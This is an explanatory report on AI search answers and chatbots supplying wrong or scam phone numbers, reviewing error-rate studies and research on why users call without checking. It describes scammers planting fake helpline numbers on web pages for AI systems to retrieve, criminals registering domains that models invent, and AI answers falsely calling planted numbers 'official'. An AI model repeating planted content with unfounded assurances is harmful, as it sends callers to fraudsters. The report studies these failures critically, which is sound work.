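The opposing view is that the assistant made a false claim of its own, because it presented a number from a file by an unknown author on somebody else's website as the airline's official hotline. Ram Varadarajan, who heads the security firm Acalvio, says in Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) that AI summaries "effectively 'launder' misinformation into authoritative answers". If he is right, the scammer supplied the number, but the AI system added the unfounded assurance that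 it was official.

When an assistant calls a scam number "official", it may have copied the word from the page it read or from the user's question, so the word itself isn't good evidence that the model made anything up. All 14 of the fake sites that Cyjax found had "official" in their web address, so a model that took a number from one of them and called it official would have copied the word as well. In the Emirates test, the researchers put "official" in their question, and the assistant may have picked it up from there.

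The British Airways answer is harder to defend because it included the factual claim that customers commonly use the line, whereas anyone can call their own number official. A scam page may have made that claim too. If none did, the answer combined a planted number with a hallucination about how many people use it. Checking this would require comparing each sentence of the answer with every page the system retrieved.

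Neither side has a good description for answers that leave out a conflict between sources. For example, a system might retrieve the airline's own page with one number and five scam pages with another, then give only the scammers' number. Every word of that answer has a source, so it is not a hallucination in the strict sense, but the customer would badly want to know about the conflict. Perplexity's reply to Gizmodo shows that an AI system can detect such a conflict and report it to the user.

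OpenAI's researchers use a looser definition, under which any plausible falsehood is a hallucination, including a planted number, so the disagreement is partly about words. Deng's narrower use is still better for phone numbers because it separates errors that need different remedies. The objection about "official" is correct when an answer gives an assurance that no page contained, but the number itself still came from a page.

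### Which remedies could work

The usual remedies for hallucination are to train a model to decline to answer when it is uncertain, or to check that every statement in an answer appears on a page it cites. Both should reduce invented numbers, but they are unlikely to stop planted ones, because a planted number does appear on a page the model can cite. More scam pages listing the number would only make the answer look better supported.

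Removing the pages where scammers have planted numbers helps, but it is slow work when thousands of new posts appear each day. Globes reports that even after a site deletes a post, AI systems can still draw on copies stored elsewhere, such as in the Internet Archive. A university can delete a scammer's file from its own server but has no control over these copies.

A more promising approach is for an AI system to accept a company's phone number only if it appears on the company's own website, however many other pages list a different one. The system would then ignore Cyjax's 154 pages. The same rule would exclude many outdated numbers found in old directories. But it would leave some customers without an answer, because many small businesses have no website and some large companies hide their number or don't have one. The system would also need a reliable way to tell a company's real site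 from a fake one with "official" in its address.

To avoid false assurances, the system could call a number official only when it comes from the company, and otherwise name the page where it found the number. Many people would hesitate if they read "A file on a university website lists this number for Emirates." This is probably the easiest change to make, but the scammer's number would still be on the screen, and people in a hurry might call it anyway.

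The label can also affect who deals with a complaint. Google told the Dark Sourcery researchers that misleading AI answers fall outside its reward programme for reports of security flaws. A team that works on hallucinations might not address the problem either if its tests only measure whether answers match their sources.

Hallucination and planting can also be two stages of the same attack. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that criminals register web addresses that language models have invented, so that people who follow the AI's suggestion arrive at a site the criminals control. The group predicted some of these addresses 18 to 51 days before anyone registered them. A check against the web would catch an invented address while no site existed there, but might approve it a few weeks later. None of the investigations into planted phone numbers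 describes an equivalent attack.

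## How often the numbers are wrong

Many companies have more than one correct phone number. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, gives the example of IHG Hotels. A Google search for the group's number produced an AI Overview with 1-888-2-IHG-NOW. Another AI system might give an 877 number from Pissed Consumer, a complaints site. IHG's own website lists different numbers for different countries. Seer thinks all of these may reach IHG.

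For a caller, a number is correct if the company answers it and can deal with the request. A hotel group's press office number belongs to the group, but it doesn't help someone change a booking. The only sure way to check a number is to call it. The researchers who have measured error rates instead compared the numbers with written records, and their choice of record can change the result a lot. If the record is IHG's American page, the group's British line counts as an error. The number 1-888-2-IHG-NOW might also count as an error if the researchers' program compares only digits.

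### Seer's test of company phone numbers

Seer became interested in the problem after a Reddit post about ChatGPT giving a scam number for Chase Bank. Wil Reynolds, Seer's chief executive, asked six AI systems for Seer's own phone number. Four gave a number, and only one was correct. Nick Haigler, who leads research and development at the agency, then asked seven products 178 questions such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Meta's assistant, Google's AI Mode and Google's AI Overviews. The questions covered companies in industries such as banking, travel, healthcare, technology and retail.

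The AI products gave a number in 91% of their answers. Perplexity and AI Mode gave one in 99% of theirs, and ChatGPT in 97%. Answers without a number usually directed the user to the company's website, said that the system lacked current contact details, or said that the company had no phone support. The customer looking for Swiggy Instamart's helpline needed the last of these answers, because the helpline does not exist.

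Seer checked the numbers in three ways.

| Seer compared the number with | Matches | Why a genuine company number might not match |
|---|---|---|
| The company's customer-service pages | 64% | It belongs to another department or country and is on a different page |
| The company's Google business listing | 27% | The listing shows the head office, not customer service |
| The page that the answer cited | 93% | The page has changed, or shows the number in another format |

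The business listing was a poor way to check answers to these questions. Someone who asks for Chase's number usually wants customer service, and Seer itself suspects that the listings tend to show corporate numbers. A low match rate with the listings could even be a good sign, if the AI products were giving customer service numbers instead of corporate ones.

The customer-service pages are a better check. Seer didn't find 36% of the AI's numbers on those pages, and Seer's headline reports this as AI getting the number wrong 36% of the time. The 36% includes genuine lines that the company lists elsewhere, as well as old numbers, strangers' numbers and scammers' numbers, and Seer didn't work out how many there were of each. Seer acknowledges that companies with several numbers "muddy the signal". If Seer picked the right pages, at most 36% of the numbers belonged to somebody other than the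 company, and the true share could be far lower.

When an answer cited a page, the number was on that page 93% of the time, so the AI had probably copied it. The other 7% may have been invented, though some may have come from pages that changed after the AI read them. If Seer's percentages all cover the same answers, the AI copied at least 29 of the 36 percentage points of mismatches, or about four in five, from a cited page.

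Misattributed and planted numbers can still pass this check. The 93% also doesn't cover answers without a source, which are the most likely to contain guessed numbers.

Seer also ranked the products, with Gemini the most accurate at 89% and ChatGPT the least at 68%. These figures don't fit any of the three checks, because an average across the seven products would have to fall between 68% and 89%, and the checks averaged 64%, 27% and 93%. The product figures seem to be based on another measure, perhaps a combination of the checks or a subset of the answers, so they are weak evidence that Gemini is better than ChatGPT at phone numbers.

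Seer sells services that help brands appear in AI answers, and its article ends by offering them. Seer therefore benefits from an alarming headline, although it published the 93% figure next to that headline. The article is undated and names products rather than model versions, so its percentages may not hold for current models.

The agency later ran a longer test on only its own brand, putting questions to six of the products from May 1 to June 9, 2026. Seer Interactive's *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* reports that when the products did answer, they were mostly right. The questions went well beyond phone numbers, but declining nearly a third of the questions about a mid-sized agency is still quite different from supplying a number 91% of the time.

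### Where the numbers came from

Only 41% of the citations in Seer's phone number test were to the companies' own websites. The rest were to third parties, most often GetHuman, a directory of customer service numbers for many companies. When an answer cited GetHuman, the number it gave matched the one listed there 83% of the time. In the remaining cases, the AI may have taken the number from another page it cited.

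The 83% doesn't measure how often GetHuman is right. It does suggest how often a mistake there would reach the user.

The AI products used different sources for different industries. For telecoms companies, they relied heavily on GetHuman and Google Maps. For business software, they used ZoomInfo and Seamless.ai, which sell contact data to salespeople. For video game companies, the main third-party sources were Pissed Consumer and the site of the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints about companies. For universities, however, they mostly cited the universities' own sites.

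Directories probably do well in these searches because their page titles, such as a company's name followed by "phone number", closely match the question, while the company itself may put its helpline behind several menus or a login. This also makes a second AI system less useful for checking a number. If both systems cite GetHuman, the second answer is not independent confirmation.

### Branches and small firms

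Someone checking whether a prescription is ready needs the local pharmacy's number, not the chain's national helpline. SOCi, a company that sells marketing software to chains, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity by asking for the details of about 350,000 American shops and offices, including name, address, phone number, opening hours and website.

SOCi's *2026 Local Visibility Index* (2026) puts the accuracy of this information at 68.3% for ChatGPT, 68.0% for Perplexity and 100% for Gemini. Gemini's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because SOCi checked the answers against Google Maps, which Gemini draws on. SOCi discloses this in a note under the figures. If Google Maps had an old number for a shop, Gemini would be marked right for repeating it, and ChatGPT would be marked wrong for giving the new one. SOCi's *The Factors Driving AI Visibility* gives slightly different scores,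 65.5% for ChatGPT, 69.8% for Perplexity and 99.2% for Gemini, with the same pattern.

The choice of reference data probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Localogy's *SOCi’s LVI Report Reveals How AI Is Rewriting Local Search Visibility* (2026) suggests that ChatGPT and Perplexity make more mistakes because they have no central source of location data and have to piece it together from many sites. Although this kind of listing was a bad reference for Chase's helpline, Google Maps should be a good one for a single branch's number, since the shop can usually manage its own listing.

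SOCi's scores cover all the details in a profile, with no separate figure for phone numbers, so a profile with the right number but the wrong closing time may have counted as an error. Accuracy also varied between chains. ChatGPT's profiles were accurate for 72.2% of locations of the restaurant chain Culver's, but only 58.1% of those of Batteries Plus Bulbs, a shop chain that SOCi praises for its well-kept listings.

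Independent firms may fare worse than chains. Searchable, another company that sells AI visibility services, tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini on 165 London businesses (Lagonsin, 2026). Phone numbers were among the weakest areas, along with websites, founding years, company size and services. Information was false or missing for 11% of questions about small and medium-sized firms and 7% of those about large companies. The systems made up facts 5% of the time for the smaller firms and 2% for the large ones, and confused firms with other brands 4% of the time for the smaller firms and 0.7% for the large ones.

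Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern for facts that appear rarely in the training text. One would also expect it from search, since there are fewer pages about a small firm to retrieve.

Searchable's headline, that AI described 93% of the London businesses inaccurately, is much less informative. The test produced 13,365 answers, 81 for each business, and Searchable counted a business as inaccurately described if even one of its answers was inaccurate. If just 3% of answers were wrong, and the errors fell at random, about 92% of businesses would have at least one wrong answer. Searchable also counted an answer as inaccurate if it left out a fact that was in public records, but for someone about to make a call, a missing number is much better than a wrong one.

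The false facts were probably concentrated on certain firms. Half of the smaller firms had at least one false fact in the answers about them, whereas a 5% rate of made-up facts spread evenly over 81 answers per firm would have affected nearly all of them. Some owners may therefore never see a mistake, while others get misdirected customers again and again.

Searchable checked the answers against LinkedIn profiles and records at Companies House, the British company register. The register doesn't publish phone numbers, so Searchable presumably checked those against LinkedIn, where a small firm may well have left an old number.

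In a larger test of British high street retailers, Searchable asked the same three systems more than 72,000 questions about the shops' identity, contact details and location. According to Retail Focus, the systems answered 98% of the questions, and one answer in 16 was false. About one in ten put the shop in the wrong postcode, and about one in 15 of the website answers led to a dead link, a lookalike or a different business. According to Business Up North's *More than half of Leeds' high street retailers*, when a Leeds shop's trading name didn't match its web address, the chatbots made up the more obvious address.

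Perplexity gave false answers in 10% of cases in this test, Gemini in 5% and ChatGPT in 4%. ChatGPT did slightly better than Gemini here, but was more than 30 points behind it in SOCi's test. The two companies asked about different businesses in different countries, but treating Google Maps as the correct record probably explains some of the reversal. None of these rankings is a sound basis for choosing a chatbot to find phone numbers.

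### Crisis lines

Public helpline numbers should be easier to get right than those of small firms, because thousands of pages repeat them, but the correct number depends on where the caller is. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested 29 chatbots on messages from a simulated user who becomes suicidal. Of these, 24 were built for mental health care and five were general-purpose systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini (Scienceline, 2026).

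In Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, most of the chatbots gave numbers for the United States. Only just over half could give the right emergency number, even after the researchers entered a location. A test run only in the United States would have missed the problem, because American numbers are correct there. Models probably tend to give American helplines to everyone because those helplines appear so often in English text, which is the opposite of the problem for small firms.

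Crisis numbers can also be out of date. PsyPost reports that in a 2025 study by the American research organisation RAND, ChatGPT consistently referred people to an older hotline number instead of 988, the current American suicide and crisis line. This matters less if the old number still forwards calls. When Futurism journalists posed as a suicidal person, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus often referred them to a hotline but frequently gave the wrong phone number.

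Axios' *Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) covers an August study in which newer chatbots more often encouraged users to seek support, sometimes in the same reply as harmful material. A chatbot can get better at identifying when someone needs a helpline without getting better at giving the correct number. As more replies include a hotline, more people depend on the number being right.

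### Login pages and shops

Researchers have tested web addresses more often than phone numbers, perhaps because a program can check who owns an address without calling anyone. In 2025 the security firm Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family for the login pages of 50 brands, typically posing as a user who had lost a bookmark. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the models suggested 97 different domains, the part of a web address that someone registers and owns. The right brand owned 64 of them. Another 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

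The 33 wrong domains make up 34% of the total. Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the models suggested it, so this figure doesn't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up at a site the brand doesn't own. Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times, giving a bank's real domain 98 times and two different wrong ones once each. Two of its three domains are wrong, but only 2% of its answers are. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025) repeated the 34% as a share of all the addresses suggested, which readers could easily mistake for an error rate.

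Results were worse for credit unions and regional banks than for global brands in this test too. Netcraft sells protection against fake sites, so, like Seer and Searchable, it has an interest in an alarming figure.

In a newer test, Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers and collected 2,905 answers with 20,706 links. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of the answers, or about 50 of them. This figure is more useful than the earlier 34% because it counts only answers with a dangerous link, while the 34% included harmless dead domains. Because the two figures measure different things, they don't show a decline. The answers averaged about seven links, so a user who got one of the 50 wouldn't necessarily have clicked the malicious one.

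Results from November 2026 are worse for shopping. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 or so brands and whether they had regional websites. Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Some of these sites impersonated real retailers, and others sold knock-offs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there and only 9% warned against it. Questions about regional websites were especially likely to bring up risky sites, so people who need a company's number in a particular country may also be at risk.

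Nobody appears to have published a similar test of phone numbers on late-2026 models. Podqi's results suggest that newer models haven't solved the problem, but scam shops differ enough from scam helplines that its percentages for shops don't apply to helplines.

### Accuracy and links in AI Overviews

In the most widely reported test of AI Overviews, The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to run 4,326 Google searches with questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI built to test language models. The test was not about phone numbers. One question was when Bob Marley's home became a museum. The AI Overview gave 1987, but the museum opened in 1986, according to Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article.

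Oumi found that 85% of the overviews were accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, so the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

Google objected that the study had "serious holes", that SimpleQA contains errors, and that it doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on Google's cleaned-up version of SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. That addresses the errors, but not the complaint about what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI chose questions for SimpleQA that at least one AI model had got wrong,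 so a high error rate was to be expected. It also points out that nobody checked whether users would have done better with ordinary search results.

The Times estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, a figure that Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* and others repeated. The estimate applies the 9% error rate to all of Google's more than five trillion searches a year, as if every search produced an AI Overview. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April and got an overview for 13.7% of them. At that rate, the same arithmetic gives about seven million wrong answers an hour. They got overviews for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. Someone who types "What is Chase Bank's phone number?", as Seer did, may therefore be much more likely to get an AI answer than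 someone who types "Chase phone number".

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the cited pages supported the overviews. They split the text into 98,020 claims and found that 11% lacked support. The pages didn't mention 7% of the claims, and they contradicted the other 4% or disagreed with one another about them. Oumi's figure for unsupported claims was 33%.

Much of the gap may come from what each team counted as the source. Oumi compared a claim with the passage the link highlighted, while Xu and colleagues used the text of the whole page. Someone who opens a link to find a phone number can search the whole page, so the second method is closer to what a careful user would do. Oumi's 56% is also a strict measure, because one unsupported claim is enough to fail an overview. An answer with the right number, copied from the company's own site, would fail if it added an unsupported remark about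 opening hours.

Both teams used AI models to judge the answers and had people check some of the verdicts. Oumi used its own model, HallOumi++, and found few mistakes in its verdicts on 25 accurate overviews. Xu and colleagues had two people review 100 of their model's verdicts, and the reviewers agreed with 98. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used the public version of HallOumi to judge AI Overviews about health and compared its verdicts with human judgement on 100 statements. HallOumi's verdict differed from the human one on 19, and in 16 of those the humans found support that HallOumi had missed. After correcting for such errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements in September 2026.

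Health questions are much longer and more complicated than requests for a phone number, and the overviews in that study averaged 283 words. A phone number is a short string that the AI can copy exactly, which may be why Seer found 93% of the numbers on the cited page. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well the links supported a health answer and how accurate the answer was by doctors' criteria. For phone numbers, checking the links is at least useful, because a number that isn't on any linked page may be invented.

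## Why people call without checking

A wrong number does harm only when somebody calls it. People can call a number without trusting the AI answer it came from, and someone who does trust the answer may never call. The usual explanation for calling without checking, that people trust AI too much, may therefore be true of only some callers.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Believing that AI answers are usually right (trust) is different from acting on one by dialling the number (reliance). A stranded passenger may doubt the number but call it anyway because the queue at the airline's desk is two hours long. Another may believe the number and still check the airline's website first.

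Over-reliance means acting on a wrong AI answer when a check would have revealed the error. Someone who calls a correct number without checking may have been careless, but did not over-rely on the answer. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know which answers were wrong, not just how often people say they check.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people use AI for practical tasks. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from checking and from reliance. Nearly all of the 18 studies in its summary table measured reliance, but few measured scepticism. When someone in such a study follows a wrong answer, it is often unclear whether they suspected nothing, had doubts but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

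### Measuring AI literacy

AI literacy is the knowledge of AI systems and their failures that non-expert users lack. Researchers can measure it by testing people's factual knowledge or by asking them to rate themselves. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, studied objective knowledge, according to the Advertising Research Foundation's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds*. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked people to rate their familiarity with seven terms and topics about AI and chatbots, from 1 for "none" to 5 for "fully".

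Self-ratings are quick to collect, but overconfident people score well on them. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who used chatbots more often rated their literacy higher, which could reflect real knowledge or just exposure. They also trusted chatbots more. Other researchers use education or work experience as a rough substitute, although people with plenty of either may know nothing about language models.

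### The argument in four steps

The case that AI search answers lead non-expert users to call without checking goes roughly like this:

1. An AI answer looks authoritative.
2. It removes cues that ordinary search results gave, such as the web address beside each number.
3. People with low AI literacy don't know that the answer can be wrong.
4. So they call the number without checking it.

The Tom's Guide article *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews* makes the first two points by contrasting a list of links that users evaluate themselves with an answer that reads as "confident, authoritative fact". Dan Lasker, one of the researchers behind the Dark Sourcery investigation, told Globes that people have learned to be wary of links in emails and texts but fully trust a phone number from an AI system. All of this is plausible, but experiments support some of the steps much better than others.

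### How authoritative the answer looks

The largest experiment, Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), suggests the opposite. They recruited a representative sample of 4,927 American adults and showed them responses from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Some participants learned that AI had written the text, while others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. All of them rated how far they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy.

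On average, people trusted the text less when they thought AI had written it, and were less willing to share it with a friend. The drop in trust is the less certain finding, because its significance level changed in one of Li and Aral's robustness checks. A safe reading is that the AI label did not make the text more convincing.

Surveys also suggest that people have only moderate trust in AI search summaries. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on a survey of 5,153 American adults in August 2025. Of those who had seen AI summaries, 53% had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. In another survey, which Press Gazette covered, 31% trusted AI Overviews more than ordinary results, 28% trusted them less and 41% saw no difference.

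An answer's appearance can make it more convincing. Li and Aral found that people shown AI answers with reference links trusted them more than people shown answers without links did. Broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. The effect was larger for people without a college degree and for people who had never worked in technology. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also found that citations raise trust, though it notes that more trust doesn't necessarily lead to more reliance.

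Links could also make a wrong phone number more convincing. In Li and Aral's study, links significantly raised trust on only three of nine questions, those about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, and made no clear difference on vaccines, gun control or climate change. It is unclear which group a question about an airline's phone number would resemble.

Confident wording may also make an answer seem authoritative. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) defines a "calibration gap" as the difference between how confident a model is and how confident people think it is. Such a gap is likely with a phone number, because the model may be almost certain of the area code and close to guessing the last four digits, but the number is displayed to the customer with no sign of that difference.

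Showing people where a model is uncertain makes them more cautious. When Li and Aral highlighted low-confidence text, trust fell. It fell less when they also highlighted high-confidence text. Highlighting might therefore help with an invented number, but it would probably do little about a planted one that appears on many pages.

### The missing cues

People rarely open the sources of an AI answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is based on browsing data from 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary.

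| What people did next | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% of visits | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same pattern, but it appears to use Pew's month of data from 900 Americans, so it is not independent confirmation.

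The figures don't prove that AI summaries caused people to click less. Summaries appeared far more often when the search was a question, and people with simple questions may need fewer clicks anyway. Pew also collected the results pages in April, after the original searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one recorded. Browsing data doesn't record phone calls, so it can't show whether someone who closed the browser called a number from the summary or gave up.

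Chatbot users also tend not to open the sources. In the user study from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. Most participants were still satisfied with the answers.

People describe their own behavior very differently. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Survey*, only 4% of searchers in a May 2025 poll said they don't click from AI Overviews. Both this and Pew's 1% could be true, since a person who clicks once in a hundred visits does click, but the 4% figure gives a misleading idea of how often people click.

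None of this shows that people would have been more careful with an ordinary results page. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw the text as ordinary search results clicked less and spent less time on it than people who thought it came from AI. But both groups saw the same text, so the experiment could not test what happens when one answer replaces ten competing links.

In a car-buying experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues (*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, 2023) had some people research cars with an ordinary search engine and others with an AI-based one. The AI group generally did well for the time they spent, except on one question that the researchers had designed to be difficult. Most people who made any mistake made it on that question. Yazan and colleagues, describing the same experiment, say the AI group tended to accept the first answer they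 received.

This is probably the best available model of what happens with phone numbers. People have little reason to check a tool that is right about most big companies, and they see no warning when they ask about a company it gets wrong.

### What people with low AI literacy know

Tully and colleagues found that people with lower AI literacy were typically more interested in having AI do tasks for them. The pattern held in data from several countries and in six further studies, although people in four surveys had expected otherwise. This seems to strongly support the idea that people who know little about AI don't realise it can fail.

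But Tully and colleagues explain that people with low AI literacy were more receptive to AI because they were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, not because they thought it was more capable. They also found that the link between low literacy and receptivity was tied to tasks that people think need such qualities. Writing a poem might inspire awe, but looking up a phone number probably doesn't. Being keen to use AI is also different from failing to check its answers.

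Yazan and colleagues tested directly whether people check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were right. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button to search the web, or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

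Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked correct and incorrect answers. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited.

People who said they trusted chatbots most checked least. Self-rated literacy did not significantly predict who checked. However, the study measured trust after the questions, so checking may also have affected trust. Someone who never checks doesn't discover errors that would give them a reason to lose trust.

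When the chatbot was wrong, participants who rated their literacy higher did choose the correct answer more often. Their odds of doing so rose by a factor of about 1.5 with each standard deviation of self-rated literacy. How literacy helped is less clear, because these participants were not significantly less likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answer. They may have been better at finding the right option once they had rejected the chatbot's.

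These participants came from an online research panel, two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, and the researchers gave them a search button. Customers looking for a helpline on their phones probably check less. The finding about literacy conflicts with *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, in which students who said they understood AI better were more likely to say they double-checked its output. People who see themselves as knowledgeable may also see themselves as careful, so the browser records are better evidence than the students' own accounts.

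Li and Aral found that people with a college degree, people who had worked in technology and frequent AI users all trusted AI search more than others did, which complicates the idea that people who know less trust AI more. People without a degree were initially less trusting, but links increased their trust more than they increased graduates' trust.

Many non-expert users say they distrust AI, so the claim that they don't know it can fail is too simple. But they may not know which answers to doubt, and a phone number doesn't look like something an AI system would get wrong.

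### From reading to acting

People often follow wrong advice from AI once they have asked for it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender". Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes their experiment, in which people solved reasoning problems designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot as often as they liked, without knowing that the researchers had programmed it to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one.

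According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people working alone got about 46% of the problems right. Accuracy rose to 71% when the chatbot was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong. People who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. That figure excludes people who didn't open it, so it doesn't mean that 80% of people accept wrong answers from AI.

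Following a usually reliable tool can be sensible, so a later experiment used a model that was usually wrong on the questions. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people with the model got 9% of the questions right, against 27% for people without it. Only 3% of people with the model were willing to admit they didn't know, against 44% of those without it. Among people with the model, paying for accuracy raised the share of right answers to just 16% and the share willing to admit they didn't know to just 8%.

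Over-reliance on AI answers could be more or less common for phone numbers than for reasoning problems. A caller who is unsure of an airline's number has to look it up, which is a more familiar task than logic, so callers might check more often. On the other hand, people can sometimes sense that the answer to a reasoning problem is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubts that come from the answer itself, for instance because it contradicts something the user knows, from doubts that come from knowing that a type of content is error-prone. A wrong phone number gives almost no cause for the first kind of doubt, so the caller would need to know in advance that phone numbers are error-prone.

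No study in their review varied the kind of content to see whether people become more careful with error-prone types. None of the 18 studies in their table tested phone numbers, and neither did Li and Aral, Yazan and colleagues, or Shaw and Nave. The evidence that people call AI-supplied numbers without checking comes from individual cases and from experiments on other questions. A direct test would show people the same wrong number in an AI answer and on an ordinary results page, and record what they did before dialling.

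### The claim that 92% don't check

Globes opened its article on planted numbers by saying that studies show 92% of users accept AI answers as established fact without verifying them, but it didn't name the studies.

The figure almost certainly comes from a survey by Exploding Topics, a website about trends, which Martin (2025) wrote up in *The AI Trust Gap*. In *Fallacies*, the student blogger aetherscry (2025) quotes several numbers from a news article headlined "92 Percent of People Don't Check Their AI Answers, a New Report Warns". AI Apps for Authors attributes a report with a similar title to the business magazine Inc. The numbers aetherscry quotes match those in Martin's write-up, including the 42.1% of people who had seen inaccurate or misleading AI Overviews.

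Exploding Topics surveyed 1,115 American adults and kept the 1,027 who said they had noticed more AI-generated content online. It asked how often they clicked through from AI Overviews to the source material. Of these, 7.71% said they always did. The other 92% includes the 10.97% who said they usually did, and just over 40% who said they rarely or never did.

The survey's results on trust suggest that most people don't accept AI answers as fact, although it didn't ask about this. Only 8.5% said they always trust AI Overviews, and 21% said they never do. The survey treated only clicking a link as checking, so a person who went straight to the airline's website would count as not checking. Most of the people who always clicked the links also said they always trusted the Overviews, so not clicking is a poor sign of blind trust.

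The claim has become stronger as people have repeated it. By March 2026, AI Reliance Test's *92% of People Don't Verify AI Answers* (2026) stated that 92% of users "never fact-check" AI answers. Other surveys give very different figures.

The security company F-Secure (2026) asked people how often they check chatbot answers. *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, in the National Law Review, reports another survey about verifying information from AI.

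| Survey | What it asked about | Most careful | Least careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | Clicking from AI Overviews to sources | 7.7% always | Over 40% rarely or never |
| F-Secure | Checking chatbot answers | 29.9% regularly | 35.5% rarely or never |
| National Law Review | Verifying information from AI | 17.4% always | About 12% rarely or never |

Exploding Topics belongs to Semrush, which sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI answers, and F-Secure sells protection against online threats, so both companies have a commercial interest in the topic. All three surveys also rely on people's memories of their own habits, which is a bigger problem. Their results at least agree that most people don't check every time, but that is a much weaker claim than the one in Globes.

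### Whether warning notices help

Google puts the notice "AI responses may include mistakes" under its AI answers, according to The Decoder. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings like this are among the easiest measures for a company to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

In one randomised trial, medical students received diagnostic advice with or without the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The notice made no detectable difference to how far they followed the advice. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* reports that these students gave the advice much less weight than people normally do in such experiments. They may already have been so cautious that the warning had little further effect. A customer who fully trusts AI might react differently to it.

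Some evidence supports the use of notices. Bo and colleagues, in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), tested three changes to an AI adviser on two difficult tasks. On questions from the American law school admission test, a disclaimer that stayed on screen was the best of the three at getting people to accept good advice and reject bad advice, and it didn't significantly slow them down. However, test questions invite careful thought, and the participants weren't dealing with a stressful problem such as a cancelled flight.

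Researchers have also tested warnings about AI that flatters users or agrees with them too readily. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed labels changed what people thought of the AI, but none of the labels made them less susceptible to its advice. The paper raises the question of whether notices about mistakes have the same weakness. They could well not, because flattery works partly through people's feelings and a phone number doesn't.

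Moving the disclaimer or making it bold may not help much. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small study by a school student, collected 378 ratings from 52 mostly well-educated people and found that the disclaimer's position had no significant effect. The ratings are questionable, though, because participants who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 from those who saw one in a banner at the top.

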